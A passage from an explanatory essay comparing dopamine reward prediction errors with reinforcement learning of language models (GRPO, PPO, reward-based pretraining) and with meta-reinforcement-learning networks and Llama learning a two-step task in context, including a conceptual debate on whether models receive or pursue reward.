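Dopamine also responds to errors that have nothing to do with reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine release while rats learned which neutral cues went together, before any reward was involved. Release in two regions of the striatum tracked errors in predicting those cues, and later tracked errors in predicting reward. The signal also varies across the brain. Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026), in *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, found that dopamine in the striatum mostly reflected the RPE, whereas in the prefrontal cortex and part of the amygdala stimulus intensity mattered more.

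Namboodiri and his colleagues want to replace the reward prediction error theory of dopamine with a model called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations). In their model, dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to look back for its cause. The animal learns how often a cue came before a reward, and uses this to work out how often a reward follows the cue.

Their best recent evidence is about the time between rewards. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught thirsty mice that a short tone came before a drop of sugar water. With about a minute between trials, the mice needed 94 trials on average before they licked in anticipation. With ten minutes between trials, they needed 8.8. The total training time was about the same, so leaving out nine of every ten trials cost the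 mice nothing. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials in one group and 3.6 in the other. (The rule broke down when the gap was an hour. Those mice needed 3.6 trials to learn, although the rule predicted 1.3.)

A standard TD model doesn't predict this, because its learning rate is a free parameter. ANCCR does, because it updates its link between cue and reward only when a reward arrives, and it has to learn more from each reward when rewards are rare. Burke and colleagues also tried a TD model whose learning rate they tied to the time between rewards. It fit the animals' behaviour fairly close to as well as ANCCR did, but it still needed more total time to learn when the gaps were longer, and it did not reproduce the final size of the dopamine response. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against TD learning with a fixed learning rate, but weaker evidence against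 the idea that dopamine carries an RPE.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) report evidence for TD learning in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. After mice had learned that a cue predicted reward, they were given extra rewards. Uncued extra rewards weakened the original association more than extra rewards preceded by a different cue. This favours a learner that looks forward from the cue over one that looks backward from the reward, because the original cue is missing before the extra rewards in both cases. Defenders of ANCCR reply in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* that the mice may have treated the two cues as alike. If so, every reward in the second case followed what was, to the mice, the same cue, and a backward-looking learner would also keep the association.

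*Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023) presents a third view, in which dopamine sets how much an animal learns from what it has just done. Dopamine would then act as the learning rate in the update above rather than the error, and it would still help to change connections.

The dispute is far from settled, but on either view, training on reward doesn't imply an inner RPE. On the standard account, the brain contains an RPE because it has a circuit that computes one, and if the critics are right, the best-known example of an inner RPE may not be one.

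### A prediction error about actions

One dopamine signal seems to be a teaching signal and a prediction error without being about reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found it in the tail of the striatum, the rearmost part. In their task, a mouse poked its nose into a central port, heard a burst of tones, and then had to go to the left or right port depending on whether the tones were mostly low or mostly high. Correct choices earned a reward.

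An action prediction error is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. If a mouse has gone left after high tones so often that "left" has a habit strength of 0.7, going left after another high tone produces an error of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, with or without a reward. The arithmetic is the same as for "stove" in the kettle sentence, where a predicted probability of 0.7 gave an error of −0.3 on the logit (the sign is reversed because that number is a slope of the loss). In form, this signal is closer to the error in next-token training than to a critic's error.

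Dopamine in the tail rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site, and this response behaved as the formula predicts. It shrank as the mice learned the task. It was smaller when a mouse repeated a choice after the same sound, and larger when the researchers replaced the familiar sound with white noise. A bigger or smaller reward than usual did not significantly change this response, but it changed dopamine in the ventral striatum (the lower part, which includes the nucleus accumbens) as an RPE would.

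The team then artificially released dopamine in the tail as the mice chose one particular side. Over a session, the mice came to favour that side. The stimulation didn't push them towards that side on the trials when it occurred, so it seems to have worked through learning. Stimulation when the outcome arrived had no such effect. The mice neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received the stimulation, which suggests they did not find it rewarding.

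These results call for some caution, partly because Greenstreet and colleagues left out eight mice whose recordings did show responses to reward. They judged that the optical fibres had missed the tail of the striatum, and used microscopy to check this in six of the mice. Other laboratories had also found that dopamine in the tail responds to threats, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw the same in their own mice. Two different groups of dopamine neurons may be responsible, but nobody has yet shown this for the signals in this task.

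Action prediction errors can't teach the task by themselves. In a computer model, a learner with only action prediction errors kept choosing left and right at random, because it could only repeat what it had already done. A learner with only RPEs mastered the task, and one with both kinds of error learned it faster. At first, only the RPEs helped. Once they had made the correct choices more common, the action prediction errors began to strengthen those choices as habits.

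The mice seem to go through a similar change. Silencing cells in the tail had no significant effect on their choices early in training, but the effect grew as they became experts. In the model, the habit comes to store choices that were first learned through reward, even though the updates that formed it used neither reward nor RPE.

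## A language model trained on scored answers

After pretraining, developers often train a language model further by reinforcement learning, using scores for its answers as rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a common method for this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). According to *G3PO* (2026), GRPO is often seen as the successor to proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that uses a critic. GRPO has no critic, but it still subtracts an expected reward from each answer's reward.

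### Reward as a multiplier

Both methods are policy gradients. They aim to raise the average reward, which is the sum over all possible answers of each answer's probability times its reward. A change in the weights alters the probabilities, but a given answer still earns the same score. The program therefore only needs to know how the probabilities change. The slope of a probability is the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so the slope of the average reward is

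sum over answers of: probability × reward × gradient of the log-probability

The program estimates this sum from a few sampled answers.

The reward enters this formula as a plain number. No gradient passes through the scoring rule, which can be an answer key, a set of software tests, another network or a person. The answering model doesn't need access to the scoring rule.

### Four answers, one of them right

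Suppose the program prompts a model to compute 17 × 24 and samples four answers. Only the first ends in the correct number, 408, so a checker gives the answers rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0.

The mean reward is 0.25, so the differences from the mean are 0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared difference, √0.1875, or 0.433. GRPO divides each difference by this number, which gives an advantage of 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each of the others.

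The program then copies each advantage to every token in its answer. For each token, it computes the same gradient as in next-token training and multiplies it by the advantage. Say the model gave one token in the correct answer a probability of 0.2. Next-token training would push that token's logit up in proportion to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while GRPO pushes it up in proportion to 1.73 × 0.8 = 1.39. For a token with the same probability in a wrong answer, the push is −0.58 × 0.8 = −0.46. The program averages these gradients over the tokens and answers. It also limits how much one batch can change the probabilities and usually adds a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

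A wrong answer may contain several perfectly good steps, and they get −0.58 along with the mistake.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when every answer is either right or wrong, the whole update equals the standard deviation of the scores times the difference between two directions in weight space. The first is the average direction that makes the correct answers more likely, and the second is the average direction that makes the wrong answers more likely. Here the standard deviation is 0.433, and it would reach its maximum of 0.5 if two of the four answers were correct.

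### When every answer is right

Now suppose all four answers end in 408. Each reward is 1, so the mean is 1 and every difference from it is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, so programs typically add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. All four advantages are then zero, and so is this part of the update, just as they would be if all four answers were wrong. Although the reward is as high as it can be, only the drift penalty can still change the weights.

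Bay and Yearick used solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems to estimate that 44 percent of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all incorrect. *DAPO* (2025) proposes discarding such groups and sampling more problems to fill the batch. In a training run described in *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), this filter removed 60.7 percent of the groups.

In GRPO, reward affects training only when answers to the same problem receive different scores, so even a perfect score has no effect if every answer receives one.

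### Is the advantage a reward prediction error?

Like an RPE, the advantage compares a reward with an expectation. When all four answers are correct, each has an advantage of zero, much as the fully predicted drop of juice produces an error of zero.

The expectation in GRPO is an average that the program calculates after scoring all the answers, including the one being compared. Bay and Yearick show that subtracting this average from an answer's score is the same, apart from a constant factor, as subtracting the average score of the other answers. Nothing in the system has to predict the reward. The program doesn't need to keep the average either. If the same question comes up again, it samples new answers and calculates a new average.

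Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the reward. If the reward for the correct answer had been 10 instead of 1, the advantages would still be 1.73 and −0.58, whereas an RPE would be ten times as large.

GRPO also computes no error at the point where an answer goes wrong, although something like one can arise when answers share an opening. Suppose the correct answer and one wrong answer both begin with "17 × 20 = 340", and the other two begin differently. The correct answer pushes those opening tokens up with a weight of 1.73 and the wrong one pushes them down with a weight of 0.58, so the average is 0.58 upward. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that this is equivalent to giving the opening its own reward, the average reward of the answers that share it. Here that is 0.5, and (0.5 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 0.58. (Their proof covers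 a common version of GRPO that gives every token equal weight.)

The 0.25 is a rough estimate of the value before the opening, and the 0.5 is a rough estimate of the value after it. Their difference therefore has the form of a TD error, although no line of the program calculates it. Sullivan and Koller found that shared openings were common in real training runs. After the answers diverge, each token gets only the advantage of its own answer.

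### The same answers with no baseline or with a critic

REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient method, can work without subtracting anything. PPO subtracts a critic's estimate.

| Method | Multipliers when one of four answers is right | Multipliers when all four are right | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE without a baseline | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | None |
| GRPO | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Average of the group |
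| PPO | Vary from token to token | Near zero if the critic expected success | Critic's estimate |

When all four answers are right, REINFORCE makes all four more likely and other answers less likely, even though some of those may be just as good. Over many samples these effects cancel, as the gradients in the kettle example did. For the same reason, subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the answer makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. Wen and colleagues show that, with rewards of 0 and 1, the baseline that minimizes the mean square of the multipliers is the model's current success rate on the problem. This success rate is the problem's value, or expected reward, and it is useful here for a purely statistical reason. Dividing by the standard deviation, by contrast, changes how much weight each problem gets.

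Plain REINFORCE can therefore train a network on reward without an RPE, because even the training program doesn't compute an expected reward.

With PPO, the training program does compute RPEs. Suppose the critic gives the question a value of 0.25. The value rises to 0.5 after the model writes a good first step, then falls to 0.1 after the model makes a mistake. The final answer is wrong and earns 0. Without a discount, the TD errors are 0.25, −0.4 and −0.1. PPO builds the advantage of each token from errors like these, so it can treat the good step and the mistake differently.

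DeepSeekMath gives two reasons for dropping the critic. The critic is typically another model of about the same size, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train to be accurate at every token, because usually only the last token receives a reward. According to *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026), GRPO differs from PPO only in how it constructs the advantage. The DeepSeekMath engineers removed the RPE largely to save resources, and their model still improved from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on a set of competition-level mathematics problems.

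When the critic is an extra output of the network that acts, training the critic also changes layers that the actor uses, so those layers are more likely to carry information about value.

### Reward as a filter

GRPO looks even less like a system of incentives when simplified. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) simplified it in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* to train models to reach correct answers with less text. They removed the drift penalty, the division by the standard deviation and the subtraction of the mean, then gave a reward of 1 to correct answers within a length limit and 0 to all others.

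The multipliers for the four answers are then 1, 0, 0 and 0 (if the correct one is short enough), so the wrong answers contribute nothing to the gradient. The remaining term has the same form as the gradient of ordinary likelihood training, applied to the model's own correct answers. The same equivalence holds for fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers, but here it follows from GRPO.

Zhao and colleagues call the result "reward-free". The term fits the formula better than the process, because a checker still scores every answer and the score determines whether the program trains on it. With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer on five mathematics benchmarks shrank from 10,178 to 2,186 tokens, while the model's accuracy rose from 59.0 to 59.9 percent.

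In a comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers applied the same filter but collected each training set in advance, with enough answers for 50 ordinary steps. The model's answers became only modestly shorter, and accuracy fell substantially. Two training runs can therefore use the same loss and filter but produce different models, depending on how recently the model wrote the answers it trains on.

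Despite this result, full GRPO differs from imitation because some of its weights are negative. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) calls it "Gated Reweighted SFT", meaning supervised fine-tuning with adjusted weights, but a weight of −0.58 trains the model away from an example, which ordinary fine-tuning never does. Zhao and colleagues also say that the baseline they removed helps when a model still has to become good at reasoning, whereas their models were already good at it.

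### Does the model ever get the reward?

Ringer's claim that models never "get" reward fits GRPO well. Ringer describes training as it might seem to a conscious model, which wakes up with no memories, takes some actions, suddenly falls unconscious, and wakes up again with no memories, slightly altered. In the example above, the program computes the 1.73 only after the model has written its last token. When the model next answers a question, its weights have changed, but its input doesn't include the score.

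One commenter on Ringer's essay replies that a dog's brain never gets the biscuit either, because the biscuit goes to the stomach. The tongue and nose send signals to the brain, which releases chemicals that change its connections, much as training changes a network. Another commenter doubts that there is any real difference, since a person's brain also changes slightly from moment to moment. This commenter's example is that they and GPT-3, an early large language model, both read that Paris is the capital of France, changed as a result, and can now name the capital.

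These replies are right that a learner need not perceive the signal that changes it. But the dog also tastes the biscuit, and it can remember the taste and expect another biscuit. Another reply is that a brain passes a lot of information directly from one moment to the next. A model's past answers affect its future ones only through the score and the resulting weight change, which carry much less information.

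A thought experiment from the same discussion compares two people. One never feels pain, but their habits change during sleep so that they avoid injury slightly better every day. The other feels pain and makes plans to avoid it. Both learn, but only the second can use pain when deciding what to do. A model trained with GRPO is like the first person, because the reward multiplies its weight updates and is not one of its inputs.

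Decision Transformers are nearly the reverse. They learn from recorded episodes, such as past games. The network receives the situation and the total reward that the player went on to collect, and it learns to predict the player's next action. After training, users enter the total reward they want it to achieve. Reward is an input to the network, but the weights change through an ordinary prediction loss, with no advantage to scale the update. Ringer agrees that these models "absolutely" get reward, but classes them with generative models rather than with systems that want it. If someone enters a low target, the network should imitate poor play, which would be odd behaviour for something that wanted a high score.

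A network can also receive information about its reward informally, through what it observes. One commenter mentions a game that shows the score in the corner of the screen. A language model may run software tests and read the results, which the training program later uses to calculate the model's reward.

Another objection is that "model" can include the program that adjusts the weights, in which case the model does receive the reward. That is a reasonable way to talk about the whole system, but we can't infer anything about the network's activations from it.

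Ringer also makes a stronger claim, that whatever goal a model learns will not be "get more reward", because the model doesn't see the reward. A commenter asked whether this is necessarily true. Ringer replied with the example of a rule that gives one point for every letter "e", and a model that tries to write as many as possible. Ringer would call this model an "e" maximizer, but to the commenter it is indistinguishable from a reward maximizer. Ringer defines a reward maximizer as a system that tries to make the scoring code return a high number. If someone changed the code to count the letter "t" and told the model, a reward maximizer would switch to writing "t"s, while an "e" maximizer would keep writing "e"s.

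The stronger claim doesn't follow from the weaker one, because a system can have a goal about something it can't observe. Another commenter suggests that a capable enough model might learn to imagine the rewards. GRPO keeps the score out of the model's input, which makes a goal about the score less likely to arise directly. Finding out whether language models have acquired such a goal anyway requires experiments on their behaviour.

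### Rewarding a model for predicting text

A model can be rewarded for predicting text correctly. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives a model the beginning of a text and has it reason before it guesses what comes next. The reward is 1 if the guess exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends where one of the continuation's tokens ends, and 0 otherwise. The program samples eight attempts and trains the model with GRPO.

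For example, the model might be given "She put the kettle on the", where the next word in the text is "table". If two of the eight attempts guess "table", the mean reward is again 0.25, and the advantages are 1.73 for those two and −0.58 for the other six. If no attempt guesses "table", this training does not change the weights, whereas ordinary next-token training would still raise the probability of "table".

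The two methods also favour different predictions. Next-token training moves the model's probabilities towards the true frequencies, which were 70 percent for "stove", 20 percent for "table" and 10 percent for "floor" in the earlier example. A model that guessed in those proportions would earn an average reward of 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. Always guessing "stove" would earn 0.7, so rewarding correct predictions favours that instead.

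Dong and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter model that already had some ability to reason, and trained it on competition mathematics problems and their solutions. Before training, the model correctly predicted 41.6 percent of the easiest of three sets of tokens when it answered directly, but only 3.3 percent when it reasoned first. After training, it got 45.1 percent right with reasoning. On the hardest set, the trained model reached 23.8 percent, compared with 20.4 percent for the original model answering directly. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) describes a later method that rewards a model for writing a sequence of several tokens that matches or resembles the real continuation.

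Reinforcement Pre-Training starts from a model that can already reason, and *RLP* points out that this makes it hard to tell whether the method would help a model that can't. RLP's own method rewards a thought for making the real next token more likely than it was without the thought. The probability without the thought comes from a slowly updated copy of the model. The updates are slow because the reward would shrink toward zero if the copy tracked the model with no delay, and the comparison would become out of date if the copy never changed.

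Suppose the copy gives "table" a probability of 0.2, and the model samples two thoughts. After the first thought, the model gives "table" a probability of 0.4, so the reward is ln(0.4 ÷ 0.2) = 0.69. After the second, it gives 0.3, so the reward is 0.41. The program subtracts the average, 0.55, and doubles the results to correct for the small group, which makes the advantages 0.29 and −0.29. The update therefore makes the second thought less likely, even though that thought improved the prediction, because the first improved it more.

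The training loss normally comes from log-probabilities, but here the program treats the reward as a fixed number and sends no gradient through the prediction of "table". It leaves out the usual next-token loss and changes the weights only through the tokens of the thoughts. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on a set of mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3 to 36.0 percent, while ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it only to 30.9 percent.

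The designers of this language model built a scoring rule that rewards prediction, so the model learns from that reward. But it doesn't receive the reward as an input. After each thought, the model produces a probability for every possible next token. The training program then looks up the actual next word, such as "table", and calculates the score.

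## A recurrent network with two learning algorithms

In GRPO, the reward changes a model's weights but is never an input to the model. In meta-reinforcement learning, a training program uses the reward to change a network's weights over many related tasks, and the network also receives the reward as an input while it works on each task. After enough training, the network can learn a new task from its rewards even when its weights are frozen. The outer learning algorithm is the procedure that changes the weights, and the inner one is whatever procedure the trained network carries out in its activations.

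### The network and its training

In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues used a recurrent network. Its activations at one step feed into its computation at the next, so it can carry information forward without changing its weights. It had 48 units in most experiments. At each step it received an observation (if the task had one), its last action and the reward for that action. It produced a probability for each possible action and an estimate of value.

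The outer algorithm was an actor-critic method driven by RPEs, with the actor and the critic as two outputs of one network.

In 2001, Hochreiter and colleagues trained a recurrent network that received, at each step, the correct answer to the previous question. After training, the network could learn new tasks with its weights held constant. Wang and colleagues replaced the correct answer with a reward.

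### Learning with frozen weights

The researchers first used a two-armed bandit task, a choice between two options ("arms") that pay off with unknown probabilities. The program drew a new pair of probabilities for each episode and kept them for 100 trials. After 20,000 episodes, they set the learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new episodes.

The network tried both arms and gradually settled on the better one. It lost less reward to bad choices than two standard bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, though more than the optimal method. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training settings. When the researchers removed the reward from the network's inputs, it did no better than chance. The outer algorithm couldn't make up for this, because the better arm changed from episode to episode, so no fixed preference would help.

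The inner algorithm also depended on the tasks used in training. In one set of problems, the two arms' reward probabilities always added up to 1, so a failure on the left arm was evidence that the right arm was more likely to give a reward. Networks trained on these problems did better on them than networks trained on arms with independent probabilities, but did worse on problems where the arms were independent.

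Another task had eleven arms and lasted five trials. One arm paid 5 and nine paid 1. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount showed which arm paid 5, so a payment of 0.3 meant arm 3. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first and then went straight to the best one. This earns 20.55 on average (0.55 and then four payments of 5), whereas trying the ordinary arms one by one earns 11. The network did not treat the first payment as a grade for the action it had just taken. It used the payment as a message about what to do next, and a payment of 0.3 was no worse a message than 0.9. (In this task the network received the reward as a category instead of a number, which made it easier to learn.)

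### Two learning rates

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) applied the same design to neuroscience. They proposed that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex (the front part of the brain's outer layer) to become a learning system of its own, and simulated six sets of experiments on people and animals.

One of these was a two-armed bandit with stable periods, in which the payoff probabilities stayed constant, and volatile periods, in which they reversed every 25 trials. The researchers fitted the Rescorla-Wagner model to the network's choices to estimate how fast it learned. The estimated learning rates were orders of magnitude larger than the outer algorithm's learning rate of 0.00005.

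The comparison is a little misleading because the two rates multiply different things. The outer rate sets the size of each weight update, while the inner rate describes how far a single outcome shifts the network's preferences. The inner rate also comes from a simple model fitted to the network's behaviour, not from a value found inside the network. In a similar experiment in 2016, Wang and colleagues concluded that the network's algorithm was not exactly Rescorla-Wagner.

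The inner learning rate changed with the task, which is better evidence that the two algorithms differ. Although its weights were frozen throughout, the network learned faster when payoffs were volatile, as people do, because old outcomes go out of date sooner. About 37 percent of its units tracked this volatility.

### The two-step task

Psychologists and neuroscientists use the two-step task to distinguish two kinds of learning from reward. Model-free learning directly adjusts an action's value according to how well things went afterwards. Model-based learning uses knowledge of where each action may lead, and works out the action's value from the values of those places.

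In the version Wang and colleagues used in 2018, the network first chooses left or right. Left leads to state 1 on 80 percent of trials and to state 2 on the rest, and right does the reverse. One state gives a reward 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, and these probabilities have a 2.5 percent chance of swapping on each trial.

Trials with an uncommon transition help distinguish model-free from model-based learning. Suppose the network chooses left, lands in state 2 and gets a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose left again, because left was followed by a reward. A model-based learner becomes more likely to choose right, because right is the usual way to reach state 2.

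| What happened after choosing left | Model-free learner's next choice | Model-based learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Left more likely | Left more likely |
| Common transition, no reward | Left less likely | Left less likely |
| Uncommon transition, reward | Left more likely | Right more likely |
| Uncommon transition, no reward | Left less likely | Left more likely |

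In the task's original form, each state offered a further choice and the reward probabilities drifted slowly. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated model-based and model-free learners on this version and found that both were rewarded on about 56 percent of trials, so planning brought no advantage. In a simpler version, close to the one above, the model-based learner was rewarded on 65 percent of trials and the model-free learner on 59 percent. A network trained on the simpler version can therefore earn more reward by choosing as a model-based learner does.

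The outer algorithm was model-free, since it only made actions more or less likely according to the RPEs that followed. The trained network nevertheless showed the model-based pattern, again with its weights frozen. Demircan and colleagues later had Llama perform a related task.

### Whose prediction errors?

The 2018 paper also compared the network's RPEs with those of a model-based and a model-free algorithm run on the same trials. The model-based RPEs accounted for 89 percent of the variance in the network's RPEs, while the model-free RPEs accounted for practically none (r² = 5.8 × 10⁻⁷).

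The two algorithms' RPEs are correlated with each other. Both are positive after an unexpected reward, for example. For the second figure, the researchers therefore removed from the model-free RPEs everything that the model-based ones could predict, and compared the remainder with the network's RPEs. The tiny number means that the model-free RPEs explained nothing beyond what the model-based ones did, not that they were unrelated to the network's RPEs to begin with. Both figures come from one of eight trained networks.

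Wang and colleagues calculated these RPEs from the network's value output, as a training program does for a critic. They did not show that any unit or pattern of units in the network represented them.

The result does show that the value output reflected the structure of the task. Because the network has a memory and receives the reward, it might also compute an RPE in its recurrent units. In a simulation of a different task, the researchers found units whose activity correlated with the last action, the last reward, the combination of the two, and the value of a choice. These variables are useful for learning from reward, but none of them is an RPE.

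With the weights frozen, the calculated RPEs could not have influenced the network's choices, because the value output doesn't feed back into this network and the action probabilities come from a separate output. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) describes the value layer of such a network as something to discard after training.

### Planning, or guessing which state pays?

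Calling the inner algorithm "model-based" may also overstate what it does. Akam and colleagues describe two simpler strategies that produce the same pattern of choices. One is a fixed set of responses to the last trial, such as "after a reward in state 2, choose right". The other keeps a running estimate of which state currently pays better and has a fixed response to that estimate. Neither predicts where an action will lead. Wang and colleagues cited this work in their 2016 paper and said they suspected that their network was really model-free, with a suitable representation of the situation.

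In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained a network of this kind on a two-step task. They plotted how each possible outcome changed the network's preference between the two actions, depending on its previous preference. The plots resembled those of a learner that uses Bayesian inference to track which state gives more reward, not those of standard model-based reinforcement learning.

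A Bayesian learner and a standard model-based learner differ in what they learn about the state they didn't visit. Suppose the good state is rewarded 90 percent of the time and the other state 10 percent. If a Bayesian learner starts out undecided and gets a reward in state 2, it becomes 90 percent sure that state 2 is the good one. Its estimated chance of a reward there rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and its estimate for state 1 falls to 0.18, although nothing has happened in state 1. A standard model-based learner keeps a separate value for each state, so its value for state 1 would stay at 0.5.

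This is less of a contradiction of the r² of 0.89 than it seems. The "model-based" algorithm in that comparison was not the standard one. Wang and colleagues had given it a belief about which state paid 90 percent, and it updated this belief after each outcome. So their network's RPEs matched those of an algorithm that both planned and tracked the hidden state, and the match can't tell us whether the network planned. (*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task that helps with this. Occasionally the common transitions become the uncommon ones, which makes fixed responses unreliable.)

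Alver and Precup argue that the activations of these networks generally act as a belief about which task the network faces. To test this, they compared an ordinary network with one that had its memory erased after every episode but, from the second episode on, was told which task it faced. On a bandit where one arm always gave a reward and the other never did, both networks guessed once and then always chose correctly, averaging 9.5 out of 10. If they are right, the inner algorithm is closer to recognising a familiar problem than to learning a new one.

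However, two networks can behave alike for different reasons. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, tested whether they could translate a network's internal states into the beliefs of an ideal Bayesian learner, and those beliefs back into network states, without changing how either behaved. Networks trained only on reward often chose almost perfectly, but their states translated poorly. The match was better when the recurrent part learned by predicting the next observation and reward, and the RPE-driven updates trained only the part that chose the actions. On a harder version of the eleven-armed bandit, in which the network received the reward as a plain number, only the networks trained with the prediction loss learned to use the informative arm.

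### Feeding the RPE back in

In the last of the six simulations, the network did receive the RPE. Wang and colleagues split the network into an actor and a critic, each with 48 recurrent units. The critic still received the reward. The actor received the observation, its last action and, in place of the reward, the RPE calculated from the critic's value output.

They used this network to simulate an experiment in which Stopper and colleagues altered dopamine activity in rats. The rats chose between a safe lever that always gave a small reward and a risky lever that sometimes gave a large one. When the experimenters blocked dopamine as a lever delivered a reward, the rats chose that lever less often. When the experimenters triggered dopamine after the risky lever gave no reward, the rats chose it more often.

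In the simulation, the safe arm gave a reward of 1, and the risky arm gave a reward of 4 with a probability of either 0.125 or 0.5. After training, the researchers froze the weights and changed the RPE that went into the actor. To imitate blocked dopamine, they subtracted 4 from the RPE whenever the risky arm gave a reward. For instance, if the critic had expected 1.5, the RPE would normally be 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 (ignoring later rewards), but the actor received −1.5, as if the arm had given no reward. To imitate triggered dopamine, they added 1 to the RPE whenever the risky arm gave no reward. The network's preferences shifted in the same directions as the rats'.

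During training, the RPE both determined how the weights changed and gave the actor information about the outcome of its last choice. Freezing the weights removed only the first role, so the shift in choices must have come from the actor's activations. However, the program used different numbers for the two roles, because the error in the weight update summed rewards over many later steps, and those rewards were not yet available when the actor made its next choice.

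The signal does not have to be an RPE to play the second role. The original network received the plain reward and behaved similarly on the other tasks. The researchers note that any signal closely correlated with reward, such as the taste of juice, would work.

Nobody can freeze the connections in a rat's brain, so Stopper's results are harder to interpret. The altered dopamine may have informed the rat's next choice directly, as in the simulation, or it may have quickly changed the connections behind the choice the rat had just made. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton, 2024) reports evidence against the first explanation in mice performing a two-step task. The mice's dopamine closely resembled an RPE, and rewards strongly affected their next choice. But when the researchers activated or inhibited dopamine neurons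 as a mouse learned whether it would get a reward, its next choice did not change. Activating the neurons just after the first choice did make the mice more likely to repeat it, so the stimulation was able to affect behavior.

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues reproduced these results with a network in which the RPE has only the first role. A recurrent part learns to predict what it will observe next, and a second part learns values and actions through RPEs. Rewards change the next choice because they show which state is currently yielding rewards, and the network can use this information without an RPE. An artificial RPE at the end of a trial only strengthens the last action, poking the reward port, so it does not affect whether the network goes left or right next time. At least for well-trained mice on this task, the brain seems to separate two roles that the actor's RPE combined.

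### Does the inner algorithm want reward?

These experiments show that an outer algorithm that learns from reward can produce an inner one that also learns from reward. The network needs a memory, a series of related tasks and some information about its rewards, and even then training can fail. In another of the 2018 simulations, each episode showed the network two unfamiliar images, and choosing one of them always earned a reward. Successful networks guessed once and then always chose correctly, even with images they had never seen in training. But only 28 percent of the 50 networks that Wang and colleagues trained reached the best performance.

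The two algorithms also don't have to share an objective. A network that learns from reward in its activations could be using the reward purely as evidence about which action to take. Some people raise inner algorithms as an objection to Turner's argument that reward is not the optimization target, and such a network does sound more like something that has reward as its goal than one in which reward has changed the weights.

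The simulation with the altered RPE can't show whether the actor wanted a high RPE reading. The actor would move away from an arm whose reading had dropped if it wanted a high reading, but it would do the same if it had only learned in training that a low reading usually means a bad arm. It received no other information about its payoffs, so it never had to choose between a high reading and a good result.

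Failures on unfamiliar tasks are also ambiguous. Alver and Precup cite an experiment in which a network of this kind learned to walk a simulated ant forwards but then could not walk it backwards. They explain that the network had never been trained on walking backwards, so it could not form the right belief about the new task. The failure shows that the inner algorithm does not pursue every goal the designers reward. But a network whose goal was reward would also fail if it had never learned to walk backwards.

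## A language model that tracks reward errors in a game

Reward had shaped the recurrent network's weights before the network could learn from reward in its activations. Demircan and colleagues looked for similar learning in Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta that, by their account, had only learned to predict the next token. They posted their results in October 2024 and published an extended version in 2025.

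### A game made of text

The researchers put a simplified version of the two-step task into the prompt. They told Llama to get as many points as possible and then listed earlier episodes in sentences such as "You see an apple. You pick right. You get 9 points." In each episode, Llama first picks left or right, which leads to an apple or an orange and earns no points. A second pick earns points. The same two picks always earn the same number of points.

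Llama played 100 runs of 30 episodes with frozen weights, so anything it learned about the points came from the text of the current run. For the first seven episodes of each run, a program made random picks so that the prompt covered a range of outcomes. Llama scored well above chance and often found the best pair of picks. A smaller Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, scored at roughly chance level.

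To describe how Llama learned, the researchers fitted a Q-learning model to its picks. Q-learning is a form of TD learning that keeps a value for each action in each situation. Suppose picking left at the start has a value of 4, and the best pick after seeing the apple has a value of 6. When Llama picks left, it earns nothing and sees the apple. With the researchers' discount of 0.99, the TD error is 0 + 0.99 × 6 − 4 = 1.94, so Q-learning raises the value of picking left.

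They compared this with a short-sighted model whose discount factor is zero, making it the Rescorla-Wagner model. The first pick never earns points, so the short-sighted model can't learn which first pick is better.

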